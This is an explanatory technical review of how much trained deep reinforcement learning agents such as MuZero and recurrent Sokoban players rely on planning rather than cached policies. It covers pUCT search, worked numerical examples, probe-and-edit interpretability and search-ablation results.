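# How much trained deep reinforcement learning agents use planning over their cached policies

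## Cached policies, planning, and how to tell which one an agent is using

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from reward how to act. The program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment (such as the position of the pieces on a board), picks an action, and receives a number called the reward. The agent isn't told which action was right, so it has to try actions and learn which ones bring more reward over time. This is hard because an action's good or bad effects may not appear until many steps later. Deep reinforcement learning uses large neural networks to do the learning.

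The agent learns to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + γ²Rₜ₊₂ + …

Rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 to the current return.

An agent can learn a policy, which maps what it observes to a probability for each action. It can also learn a value function, which estimates the return it can expect from a given state if it keeps behaving as it does. A third thing it can learn is a model, which predicts what an action will lead to, usually the next state and reward. Many agents don't use a model, and these are usually called model-free.

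### Stored answers and fresh ones

A policy or value is cached when it is stored in a network's trained weights and the agent retrieves it in one forward pass, without planning. This is a form of amortisation, in which training uses a great deal of computation so that each later decision needs very little.

A cached value can become outdated when rewards change. Suppose a delivery robot has learned that the left corridor ends in a reward of 10 and the right corridor in a reward of 6, each two steps away. With γ = 0.9, the stored values are 8.1 and 4.86, so the robot turns left. Then someone cuts the reward on the left to 2. The stored value is still 8.1, and the robot keeps turning left until enough trips have lowered that value below 4.86. If its engineers have frozen the weights, the value never changes. A robot whose model includes the new reward can calculate 0.9² × 2 = 1.62 before its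 next trip and turn right.

The robot with the model is doing decision-time planning, which means it works out the consequences of its possible actions just before choosing one. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) distinguishes this from background planning, in which the agent uses its model during training to improve its policy. The paper's classic example is Dyna, a method that generates imaginary experience from a model and trains the policy on it. When it acts, a Dyna agent may simply look up an action in its trained policy. So an agent that does no planning when it acts can still owe much of its skill to planning during training.

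Some agents combine planning with a cached policy. MuZero, a DeepMind agent, searches a tree of imagined futures before each move and trains its policy to reproduce the results of that search. After enough training, the policy alone may already choose the same move as the search. The search also relies on cached knowledge, because it looks only a limited distance ahead and uses a stored value function to estimate what lies beyond.

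How much of a trained agent's behaviour comes from fresh planning, and how much from the cache, is an empirical question. A stored value can remain after the reason for learning it no longer applies, unless something recomputes it. Anyone who wants to predict what an agent will do when circumstances change therefore needs to know whether its stored values are recomputed.

### What counts as planning

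Researchers disagree about what the word covers, and some of the apparent conflicts in the evidence come from this.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) take a behavioural view of planning. They trained a recurrent network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), to find out whether it would plan without an explicit model or built-in search. Many definitions would rule this out because they require explicit deliberation with a model. Guez and colleagues object that such definitions look at the mechanism and ignore its effect, which is foresight. They ask whether a definition should deny that a network is effectively planning if it has learned from examples to imitate a planner almost perfectly.

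They instead look for three properties in the agent's behavior. An agent that plans should handle a huge variety of situations, because a planner can search from any chess position, while no simple function will store an accurate value for every one. It should learn from fairly little data, since the rules of chess are easier to learn than the value of every position. It should also perform better when it has more time to compute.

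Of these properties, only the ability to benefit from extra thinking time clearly separates planning from a cached policy. A good enough cache could generalise well and learn quickly, but a network that produces its answer in a single pass can't use the extra time. The perfect imitator in the thought experiment might have excellent foresight and still rely entirely on its cached policy.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, look inside the network instead. Their worry about behavioural tests is that complicated learned rules of thumb might produce planning-like behaviour in the particular environments people happen to study. On their account an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

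1. It forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions.
2. It evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

This definition is close to older ones. Classical AI treats planning as a search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and neuroscientists have defined it as choosing actions by how desirable their outcomes are. Reinforcement learning researchers usually add that the agent must consult an explicit model of the world. Bush and colleagues don't require an explicit model, only that the agent predict consequences in some way. Their second condition, that the agent evaluate those consequences, is the hardest to establish. Researchers can watch a network replace a bad route with a better one, which looks like evaluation, but this is weaker evidence than directly observing the network comparing outcomes.

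*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes representing a plan from searching for one, both of which are often called "planning". It defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents a plan if a simple statistical model can read the plan from the network's internal state, and if changing that state changes both the plan and the agent's actions. Search also requires the agent to generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes, and select the one with the highest value.

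An agent can have a plan without searching. A commuter may know the whole route to work and not have considered an alternative in years. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC was in roughly this position: it had a plan, but they found no sign that it compared rival plans by value. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found machinery in the same network that extends partial routes and cuts back the ones that run into obstacles, which brings it somewhat closer to search.

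A plan recalled whole from memory can be as stale as a cached value. Evaluating plans protects an agent against staleness, so evidence that an agent merely holds a plan is less conclusive than it seems.

### Sokoban

Much of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the agent moves up, down, left or right around a grid of walls and floor and has to get every box onto a target square. The agent can't pull boxes. It pushes a box one square by stepping into it, but if a wall or another box is in the way, neither the agent nor the box moves.

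The usual research version has an 8×8 playing area, four boxes, four targets, and a limit of about 120 steps. The agent earns +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and +10 for finishing the level. It also loses 0.01 per step in the experiments by Guez et al. and Bush et al., and 0.1 per step in those by Taufeeque et al.

The game is hard because the agent can't pull boxes. If it pushes a box into a corner that isn't a target, the level is lost, because it would have to stand inside a wall to push the box back out. Other mistakes are less obvious. Bush and colleagues designed levels in which one box sits next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, while another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns +1 immediately, but it also blocks the corridor, so the agent can no longer finish the level and earn +10. An agent that goes for the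 nearest reward will always fail these levels. To succeed, it has to push the near box out of the way first, which only leads to a reward many steps later.

Memorising solutions doesn't help an agent much in Sokoban. The game is PSPACE-complete, which roughly means that no known method solves every level efficiently as levels grow. Guez and colleagues also used a program to generate their levels, trained the agent on 900,000 of them, and tested it on levels it had never seen. They filtered levels to make harder sets. A level went into the medium set if a small trained DRC failed it ten times in a row, and into the hard set if a stronger DRC then did the same.

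Still, an agent that plays Sokoban well may not be planning when it moves. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many popular test environments, possibly including Sokoban, require less sophisticated reasoning than they appear to. A network trained on 900,000 levels may have learned to recognise very accurately which pushes make a level unsolvable.

### Four ways to test a trained agent

Researchers have used four main measurements on trained agents. None of them changes the rewards, unlike a revaluation test, which changes the value of an outcome and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes accordingly.

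The simplest test is to switch the search off. Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero agents with search, then let the policy network choose the moves alone and compared scores across eight tasks, ranging from Atari games to Go on a small board. The drop in score measures how much the agent gains from searching when it acts. Planning may still have been important if the drop is small, because the policy learned from the search during training and may no longer need much help from it. A small drop also doesn't show that the agent would manage without search in unfamiliar situations, unless the test includes some. And an average score can hide a few states in which search helps a great deal.

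Removing the tree search removes only the planning that the designers built in. If the policy network has also learned to do some planning between input and output, that planning will be wrongly attributed to the cached policy.

One can also give the search a bigger budget. Hamrick and colleagues trained most of their agents with between 10 and 50 simulations per move, where a simulation is one pass down the tree of imagined futures, and then tested them with up to 625. If the score climbs, the extra planning is improving on the cached policy. If it stays flat, the result is harder to interpret. The policy may already have been about as good as it could get, errors in the learned model may pile up as the imagined futures get longer, or the value function may misjudge positions that the agent rarely visits. To narrow this down, Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the real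 game simulator, which removes the model's errors but not the value function's.

A DRC has no built-in search to switch off or enlarge, but an experimenter can give it more time to compute. Its internal state carries over from one step to the next, so the experimenter can hold the agent still at the start of a level while the network keeps running on the same picture. Guez and colleagues did this for up to ten steps. The weights don't change and no new information comes in, so if the agent then solves more levels, the extra computation must be responsible. That is good evidence against a simple lookup, but it doesn't show what the network is computing. The network might be comparing routes, or it might just need several passes to carry information from one side of the board to the other, without comparing anything. A gain from extra time is also weak evidence about how the agent solves the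 levels it could already solve without it, which may be the great majority.

The last and most direct measurement is to find a plan inside the network and edit it. Researchers find the plan with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a particular fact from the network's activations. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever would. A successful probe isn't enough to show that the agent uses the plan, because, as Taufeeque and colleagues point out, a network can contain information it doesn't use. A decoder can also add structure of its own. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes how a decoder that outputs a plan one action at a time can predict later actions from earlier ones, even where the network's activations only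 weakly specify them.

Hence the editing. For each answer a probe can give, such as "a box will leave this square to the right", training produces a vector w. Bush and colleagues add that vector to the network's activation g at the chosen square:

g′ = g + w

Researchers then check whether the agent follows the route they wrote into the network, using random vectors of similar size as a control. If the agent follows the edited route and ignores the random edits, the plan is steering its behaviour, which no behavioural test can establish. But this doesn't show where the original plan came from, because the edit would have the same effect whether the network had recalled the whole route from its weights or had just worked it out. Distinguishing the two requires observing how the plan forms from one internal pass to the next.

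## How MuZero combines a learned policy with tree search

MuZero grew out of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and shogi by searching ahead with the rules of each game built in. MuZero learns a model of its environment, without being given the rules, and searches inside that model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and set a record average score across 57 Atari video games, where planning had historically worked poorly.

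The policy guides the search and is trained on its output, so this section first describes how MuZero makes a single decision, then how training uses the result.

### The learned model

The model consists of three functions, which MuZero trains together:

- The encoder h turns the agent's recent observations into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers inside the network: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ). In Go the input is the last eight board positions. In Atari it is the last 32 frames and the actions that led to them.
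- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ). Here k counts imagined steps into the future.
- The prediction function f has two outputs, or heads. One gives a policy and the other a value: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

MuZero trains its hidden states only to yield accurate rewards, policies and values, so they don't have to resemble a board or a screen. It rules out illegal moves at the current position, but deeper in the tree it doesn't check moves against the rules and relies on the network having learned not to suggest illegal ones.

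### One decision, step by step

The search tree starts with only a root, the current hidden state s⁰. Each simulation goes down the tree, adds one node and carries a result back up. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

**Selection.** At each node s already in the tree, the search follows the action with the highest score under a formula called pUCT:

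score(s,a) = Q(s,a) + P(s,a) · C · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

C = c₁ + log((Σ_b N(s,b) + c₂ + 1) / c₂)

- Q(s,a) is the average return of the simulations that have taken action a from s. It starts at 0.
- P(s,a) is the policy prior, meaning the probability that the policy head gives to a.
- N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have taken a from s, and Σ_b N(s,b) is the total over all actions b.
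- C sets how much the prior counts relative to Q. The constants are c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652, so the log term is tiny in a short search. At 50 simulations it adds less than 0.003.

The second part of the score is a bonus for actions that the policy favours and the search has rarely tried. Each visit to an action shrinks that action's bonus, while visits to other actions slowly raise it. The search therefore eventually tries even actions with a small prior, but this may take many simulations.

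Atari scores can be any size, so MuZero rescales the Q values to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found in the tree so far. At the root, it mixes random noise into the priors so that the search occasionally tries moves to which the policy gives low probability.

**Expansion** begins when the search picks an action it hasn't yet tried from a node. The dynamics function predicts the reward and the next hidden state, which the search adds to the tree as a leaf. The prediction function then estimates the leaf's value and assigns a prior probability to each action available there.

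**Backup.** Suppose the leaf is l steps below the root. For each depth k on the path, the search calculates the return from that point on:

Gᵏ = rᵏ⁺¹ + γrᵏ⁺² + … + γˡ⁻ᵏ⁻¹rˡ + γˡ⁻ᵏvˡ

The r terms are the predicted rewards along the path, γ is the discount factor, and vˡ is the value head's estimate for the leaf. The search averages Gᵏ into the Q value of the action it took at depth k and adds one to that action's visit count.

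**The final choice.** When the budget runs out, MuZero chooses by visits and ignores which action has the highest Q. The probability of action a is

π(a) = N(s⁰,a)^(1/T) / Σ_b N(s⁰,b)^(1/T)

T is a temperature, which Schrittwieser and colleagues lowered from 1 to 0.25 during Atari training. If two actions have 30 and 20 visits, the first has a 60% chance of being chosen at T = 1 and about an 84% chance at T = 0.25. Choosing by visit count is more cautious than choosing by average value, because one overestimated leaf can give an action a high Q after a single visit, but an action gets many visits only if its score stays high.

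### A search that starts with the wrong favourite

A small example shows how strongly the prior can affect the outcome. Suppose the policy gives action A a prior of 0.8 and action B a prior of 0.2, but B is better because every simulation through B returns 0.7 and every simulation through A returns 0.5. The constant is 1.25, untried actions have a Q of 0, and ties go to the action with the higher prior. The example omits the rescaling, the root noise and the log term to keep the arithmetic simple.

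Both scores are 0 at the start, so the first simulation goes to A. It keeps going to A for some time, because B's Q of 0 leaves it with nothing but its bonus. After ten simulations, all of them through A, the scores are:

- A: 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.25 × √10 / 11 ≈ 0.787
- B: 0 + 0.2 × 1.25 × √10 / 1 ≈ 0.791

B is now slightly ahead, so the eleventh simulation tries it for the first time. An agent limited to 10 simulations would never have examined B.

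Once B's Q rises to 0.7, B takes the next five simulations as well, and then the two actions mostly alternate:

| Simulations so far | Visits to A | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 16 | 10 | 6 |
| 30 | 17 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 55 | 27 | 28 |
| 57 | 28 | 29 |

The search takes 11 simulations to discover B, the better action. At 50 simulations, the standard Atari budget, A and B are exactly tied, so the search gives the agent no reason to choose one over the other. B first leads at 55 simulations, A ties it at 56, and B stays ahead from 57 on.

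Much of the initial delay comes from scoring untried actions as 0. If B had started at 0.54, the prior-weighted average of the two values, the search would have tried it on the fourth simulation.

### How the search trains the policy

MuZero stores every move it makes, along with the search's visit shares and its estimate of the root's value. In training, it takes a stored position, feeds the actions the agent actually took through the dynamics function for five steps, and compares the predictions with what happened. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

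lₜ(θ) = Σₖ [ ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs over steps k = 0 to 5, θ stands for the network's weights, and the last term discourages large weights. The other terms compare each prediction with its target:

- The target for the predicted reward rᵏ is the observed reward u.
- The target for the value vᵏ is z. In board games z is the game's final result. In Atari it is the next ten observed rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows: zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γ⁹uₜ₊₁₀ + γ¹⁰νₜ₊₁₀, where ν is the root value from the later search.
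- The target for the policy pᵏ is π, the visit shares from the search. The penalty is the cross-entropy, −Σₐ π(a) log pᵏ(a), which is smallest when the policy head outputs exactly those shares.

The policy target copies the results of search into the cached policy. In the example with 50 simulations, the target for B is 25/50 = 0.5, so training raises B's prior from 0.2 towards 0.5. If the network matches that target perfectly, the next search starts from even priors, and B gets roughly three quarters of the 50 visits. After another round of training and search, B gets nearly nine tenths. By then the policy head will usually pick B without search, even though each search still uses 50 simulations.

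The same loop can also entrench a mistake. With a budget of 10 simulations, the visit shares are 1 for A and 0 for B, so training lowers B's prior. If the prior falls to 0.1, a search won't try B until the 32nd simulation. The root noise is partly meant to break this cycle.

### Why this is policy iteration

Policy iteration, a much older method for solving decision problems, alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Evaluation computes Qπ(s,a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy π afterwards. Improvement creates a new policy that puts more probability on actions with a higher Qπ. If the evaluation is exact, the new policy is at least as good as the old one from every state, because choosing a better action once and then returning to the old policy can't lower the expected return, and the same reasoning applies at every later state.

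Hamrick and colleagues describe MuZero as an approximate version of policy iteration. Search is the improvement step, and training the value head is the evaluation step. Training the policy head stores the improvement in the network, so the next search starts from the improved policy.

It is only approximate because the values are estimates. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, separate two properties that are easy to run together. A new policy π′ is greedier than π if it scores at least as well on the current estimates:

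Σₐ π′(a)Q(s,a) ≥ Σₐ π(a)Q(s,a)

A new policy improves on the old one if it earns at least as much return from every state, and more from at least one. A policy that is greedier with respect to the action values Q is better when Q is exact, but when Q is only an estimate, it may favor actions because of errors in that estimate.

*Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) points out that MuZero's visit counts don't guarantee the greedier policy. In the two-action example, sampling from the raw prior earns 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54 on average. A search with 10 simulations always chooses A and earns only 0.5, even though every value in the search is correct. The visit shares don't beat the prior in this example until the thirteenth simulation.

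In practice, training the policy to copy the search works well. Schrittwieser and colleagues compared the raw policy with the full search throughout training on the Atari game Ms. Pacman. The search consistently performed better, so the policy always had something to copy. In Go the gap was much larger. They also trained a version on Ms. Pacman with only 6 simulations per move, fewer than the game's 8 actions, and it still learned an effective policy. The search couldn't compare every action on a single move, but noise and sampling varied which actions it tried over the many moves the agent played.

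Schrittwieser and colleagues also replaced MuZero's training with Q-learning, a standard method that learns action values without search, and compared the two on Ms. Pacman. With the same network size and amount of training, the Q-learning version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. They suspect that search gives a stronger learning signal than Q-learning's targets, which are noisy and biased.

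### What the visit counts are approximating

The pUCT formula began as a handcrafted heuristic. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out what it computes. They showed that the visit shares track the policy y that maximises

Σₐ Q(a)y(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

The first term favors policies that put more probability on actions with high values. The second penalizes departures from the prior P, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical. Several successful model-free methods update their policies by solving this kind of problem, so MuZero is closer to them than one would expect from its use of tree search.

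The weight of the penalty depends on the number of simulations N and the number of actions |A|:

λ = c · √N / (|A| + N)

For large N, λ falls roughly as 1/√N, so the search relies less on the prior the longer it runs. In the two-action example, λ is 0.33 after 10 simulations, 0.17 after 50 and 0.04 after 800. With 800 simulations, B would get about 83% of the visits.

The formula can also be used to estimate how much search is needed to overturn a prior. With a value gap of 0.2 between A and B, the optimum starts to favour B at about 52 simulations, close to the earlier count. If B were worth only 0.55, a gap of 0.05, it would take around 900. Cutting the gap to a quarter multiplies the number of simulations needed by about sixteen, so a short search can correct a policy's large mistakes but will mostly leave its small ones uncorrected.

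Grill and colleagues argue that the exact solution is better than the visit counts when the simulation budget is small. Counts are slow to reflect a good result. After B's first visit in the example, B has 1 of 11 visits, or 9%, while the exact solution already gives it 34%. Counts are also coarse, since five simulations can only produce multiples of a fifth. And an action with no visits gets zero probability in the training target, however good it may be.

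A test of this used a version of MuZero that searched, acted and learned with the exact solution. The experiments used a scaled-down MuZero with settings tuned for the original algorithm, which should favour the original if anything. On Ms. Pacman with 5 simulations per move, the new version learned faster and scored far higher, mostly because of its better training target. The two versions became comparable at about 24 simulations, and at 50 the new one kept a slight lead, mostly because of the change within the search. The smaller gap fits the theory, because the visit counts get closer to the exact solution as they grow.

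Gumbel MuZero, a later variant, addresses the same problem. As *MiniZero* (2023) describes it, the search samples a set of candidate actions at the root and gradually concentrates its simulations on the better ones. It builds the policy target from Q values instead of visit counts, using the value network to estimate values for actions it hasn't tried. This restores the guarantee of improvement at small simulation budgets, provided the values are right, but part of the search result is then a stored estimate that hasn't been updated by simulation.

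### How much of the search comes from the cache

Even an ordinary MuZero search depends heavily on stored values. Seen from the root, a simulation that ends l steps down returns

G⁰ = r¹ + γr² + … + γˡ⁻¹rˡ + γˡvˡ

If no reward falls inside the branch, every r is zero and this shrinks to

G⁰ = γˡvˡ

which is just the leaf's stored value with a discount. Schrittwieser and colleagues used γ = 0.997 in Atari, so a five-step branch without rewards returns 98.5% of whatever the value head outputs at the end of it.

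In board games, every value that MuZero's search averages comes from the trained network. A search in Go might run 800 simulations, and because there is no discount and no reward before the end of the game, each simulation returns the leaf value unchanged. AlphaZero used the true result whenever its search reached the end of a game, but MuZero uses the value head's prediction there too.

Search can still help because it applies the cache to positions other than the current one. A value function may be wrong about the current position because it doesn't account for a coming capture, yet be right about the position three moves later, after the capture has happened. Search uses that later value to improve the estimate for the current position. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues prove a version of this. If an agent plans perfectly within a limited set of states and uses the exact value of its current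 policy at the edge of that set, the result is at least as good as looking one step ahead and at most as good as the true optimum. The plan can account for what happens beyond the edge only through the value function.

When leaf values are wrong, the search passes the errors up the tree. If B's true value in the example were 0.3 but its stored value were still 0.7, more simulations would steadily move the agent from the better action to the worse one. This is a real danger because value estimates tend to be least reliable for actions the policy rarely takes. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues try to reduce the problem by giving less weight to estimates based on few simulations. In 9×9 Go, this raised the strength of a Gumbel version of AlphaZero by 108 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 65% of games against the original. But visit counts can't be used to detect an error that all the leaves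 share.

The rewards inside the tree are cached too, because the dynamics function predicts them from trained weights. If the delivery robot's left-hand reward dropped from 10 to 2, a MuZero search with frozen weights could easily reach that reward, but the model would still predict 10, so the search would return the old value of 8.1. The robot would turn right only if its observations showed the change and training had taught the network how to interpret it.

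## What is lost when search is switched off after training

If the policy learns to imitate search well enough during training, it should be able to play without search. Hamrick and colleagues switched search off at test time. They also removed it from different parts of training to find out where the policy's skill came from.

### Eight tasks and five ways to use search

| Task | What the agent has to do | Simulations per move |
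|---|---|---|
| Minipacman | Collect food in a small, randomly generated maze while avoiding ghosts | 10 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto targets | 25 |
| 9×9 Go | Beat Pachi, a Go program of strong amateur level | 150 |
| Ms. Pacman | Play the full Atari maze game | 50 |
| Hero | Rescue trapped miners in an Atari game where rewards are rare | 50 |
| Acrobot | Swing up a double pendulum and balance it, with reward only near the top | 50 |
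| Cheetah | Make a simulated cheetah run | 50 |
| Humanoid | Make a simulated human figure stand up | 50 |

Hamrick and colleagues trained ten agents per task, identical except for the random seed, and reported the median.

During training, MuZero's search does two jobs. It produces the visit shares that the policy learns to copy, and it picks the moves, which determines what situations the agent gets to learn from. At test time it only picks moves. The five variants use full search for some of these jobs and something cheaper for the rest:

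| Variant | Source of policy targets | Picks moves in training | Picks moves at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One-step lookahead | Policy | Policy | 46.7% |
| Learn | Full search | Policy | Policy | 68.5% |
| Data | One-step lookahead | Full search | Policy | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Full search | Full search | Policy | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Full search | Full search | Full search | 100% |

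The One-Step variant simulates a single action and evaluates the state it leads to. It also trains its model to predict only one step ahead, while the other variants train theirs to predict five, so it is close to an agent without a model.

The scores put all eight tasks on one scale, on which an untrained network gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%:

normalised score = 100 × (score − untrained score) / (full MuZero's score − untrained score)

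Learn+Data trains exactly as full MuZero does and differs only in having search switched off at test time. Its median is 9.7 points below full MuZero's. Adding both uses of search to training raises the median by 43.6 points over One-Step, so about four fifths of the total gain comes from search during training.

Hamrick and colleagues also ran their fully trained agents with and without search on every task except Go. Search added 7.4 points on those tasks, which is close to the first result.

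During training, search can choose the agent's moves and produce the targets its policy learns from, and the importance of each use varies by task. In Sokoban, the Data variant used search to pick good moves throughout training, but its policy learned from one-step lookahead. It solved nothing and scored 0%. In Acrobot, using search to choose moves mattered more. The Learn variant, which had full search for its targets but let the raw policy choose the moves, scored −0.1%, slightly worse than an untrained network.

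The Learn variant did obtain reward on Acrobot once Hamrick and colleagues also trained its model to predict what the agent would observe, so the raw policy's failure to find the rare reward by chance can't fully explain the original result. They concluded that the original model had been too poor to support the search. The extra training otherwise changed little about how much each use of search contributed.

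### The loss task by task

The median of 90.3% is a poor guide to any particular task. If the Learn+Data agents had scored zero in both Acrobot and Go, the median would have been exactly the same. The mean is 81%, and the individual results run from a loss of two thirds to no loss at all:

| Task | With search | Search switched off | Normalised score with search off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 620 | 203 | 32.6% |
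| 9×9 Go | 72% of games won | 40% of games won | 55.5% |
| Humanoid | 788 | 692 | 87.7% |
| Sokoban | 97% of levels solved | 85% of levels solved | 88.1% |
| Ms. Pacman | 45,347 | 41,960 | 92.5% |
| Cheetah | 886 | 840 | 94.8% |
| Minipacman | 310 | 300 | 96.8% |
| Hero | 29,917 | 29,970 | 100.3% |

Performance in Acrobot and Go depends heavily on search, and the difference is much too large to be explained by random seeds. The best of the ten Acrobot agents scored 291 without search, lower than the 591 that the worst agent scored with it. In Go, the fall from 72% to 40% corresponds to a loss of about 235 Elo points.

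In Sokoban, switching off search raises the share of unsolved levels from 3% to 15%, about five times as many failures, though the loss looks mild on the normalised scale. Whether the loss is small depends on what one wants to predict, because the policy is a very good guide to the agent's typical behaviour but a much worse guide to whether it will ruin a level.

These two readings are consistent because one bad push can make a Sokoban level unsolvable. Suppose each level contains ten pushes where a mistake would do this, and that mistakes are independent. An agent needs to get 98.4% of those pushes right to solve 85% of levels, and 99.7% to solve 97%. So search could change very few of the policy's moves and still prevent four out of five failures.

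The 85% is also impressive in itself, because a single pass through a network was enough to solve most levels of a game that people often use to test planning. With search off, each observation goes once through the encoder and the policy head, neither of which is recurrent. The Sokoban agent does contain a small DRC, but it serves as the dynamics function, which runs only during search.

The results for the remaining tasks are less clear. Minipacman scores drop by only about 3% without search, but the drop is consistent, since the best agent without search scored below the worst agent with it. Hero's scores range from roughly 14,000 to 37,000 between seeds with or without search, so the 100.3% is weak evidence that search is useless there. The ranges also overlap in Humanoid and Cheetah, but Cheetah's lowest score was 592 without search and 868 with it, so the median may understate the risk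 of relying on the policy alone.

### How much search the policy needs to learn from

Most of the benefit of search comes through training. Hamrick and colleagues tested how elaborate the training search has to be by varying three of its settings and measuring how well each resulting policy played without search.

**Tree depth.** With the number of simulations fixed, limiting the tree to one, two, three or five imagined steps made little difference in most tasks compared with leaving it unlimited. A limit of two steps produced a reasonably strong policy even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper trees helped in both, as well as in Acrobot and Ms. Pacman. In Go, the score rose almost consistently with depth (rank correlation 0.96), while in Minipacman deeper trees produced worse policies (−0.88).

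A search that looks only two moves ahead can train a policy to play Sokoban, even though the benefit of a push may come dozens of moves later. This is probably because training on later rewards and later searches carries information about distant outcomes back to the values of earlier positions, a few steps at a time. After many rounds, those values reflect events far more than two moves ahead. Much of the foresight is then cached, and the search only needs to compare a few nearby options.

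Hamrick and colleagues applied the pUCT formula only down to a chosen depth, below which the search sampled actions from the policy. At the smallest depth, the formula selected only the immediate move in each simulation, and the policy selected the rest. This worked as well as using the formula at every depth in all tasks except Go, where the evidence that greater depth helped was suggestive (a rank correlation of 0.52, with p = 0.06 after correction for multiple tests). A search this simple doesn't need a tree, so it is much easier to run in parallel.

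More simulations during training generally gave a better policy, but in many tasks, policies trained with too many were worse than those trained with a moderate number. Two simulations per move were enough for an agent to learn Ms. Pacman well, while Go agents didn't learn at all with few simulations.

The result for two simulations depends on a change to the training target. In place of visit shares, Hamrick and colleagues used

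π(a) ∝ P(a) · exp(Q(a) / 0.1)

Here P is the policy prior and Q is the value found by search. In the earlier two-action example, this target gives the better action B a 65% probability as soon as the search has tried each action once. With visit shares as the target, B became the more probable action only after more than 50 simulations.

### Reasons for caution

Hamrick and colleagues suggest that in many standard environments it may be sensible to skip search at test time to save computation. That is reasonable advice for getting a good score efficiently, but a much weaker basis for concluding that trained agents hardly use planning.

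Normalised scores depend on the scale chosen for each task. In Go, the policy alone gets 55.5% because the opponent, Pachi, is close in strength to the agent both with and without search. Against an opponent 400 Elo points weaker, the agent would win about 96% of its games with search and 87% without it. The normalised score would then be 90%, even though the agent would rely on search just as much.

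Full MuZero is also a modest baseline, because most of these agents search very little. The search budget for Go was less than a fifth of what Schrittwieser and colleagues used in board games, and the eight tasks don't include chess or full-size Go. A policy that nearly matches 25 simulations might still be far behind a much larger search. Giving a trained agent a bigger budget is one way to check, though it helped less than one might expect.

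A smaller problem is that the agents pick their moves differently with and without search. Without search, the agent draws its move at random from the policy's probabilities. Full MuZero draws from the visit shares, but at a temperature that falls to about 0.05 in Sokoban during training, so it almost always plays its most visited move. Some of the extra Sokoban failures may therefore be unlucky draws, which an agent that always took the policy's most probable move would avoid.

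The most serious limit is that Hamrick and colleagues tested each agent only on the task it was trained on, with the same rules and rewards. Most of the tasks were also deterministic, and the agent could observe nearly everything it needed to know. These conditions are ideal for a cached policy, so the results don't show what happens when the policy is out of date.

### Agents that never had a deep search

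An agent does not always need deep search during training, despite the One-Step variant's 46.7%. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka et al., 2021) introduced an agent that always acts straight from its policy network and looks only one step ahead when updating it. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 1,041% of human performance, against 1,047% for the latest version of MuZero. Each figure comes from two seeds and has a standard error of 40 points, so the two agents were effectively tied.

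Muesli learns a model that predicts rewards, values and policies five steps ahead, and the errors in those predictions help train the layers that the policy also uses. When Hessel and colleagues trained the model to predict just one step, the score dropped, even though the policy update uses only one step of lookahead. One-Step also had a one-step model, and its policy update differed from Muesli's, so its low score reflects more than the absence of deep search.

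Go was again the exception. Muesli's policy won about 75% of its 9×9 games against Pachi without search, but an agent that used MuZero's search throughout did better. Letting the trained Muesli agent search at test time closed part of the gap. Hamrick and colleagues' policy won 40% of its games against Pachi without search. The two policies were trained too differently for a direct comparison, but Muesli's result shows that a network can win well over 40% of these games without search.

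### Later tests in robot control

Research on simulated robots has since produced a much larger loss from switching planning off. TD-MPC2 is an agent that imagines 512 sequences of actions, each three steps long, and refines them over six rounds before every move. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, took trained TD-MPC2 agents and let their policy networks act alone:

| Benchmark | With planning | Policy only |
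|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control (simulated bodies and pendulums) | 657 | 367 |
| HumanoidBench (whole-body humanoid tasks) | 761 | 224 |
| Meta-World (robot-arm tasks, share solved) | 0.67 | 0.38 |

The agents lost over 40% of their score on two benchmarks and about 70% on HumanoidBench. These figures are raw averages over tasks that vary a lot, so they aren't on the same scale as the MuZero results, but the agents plainly lost more than MuZero typically did.

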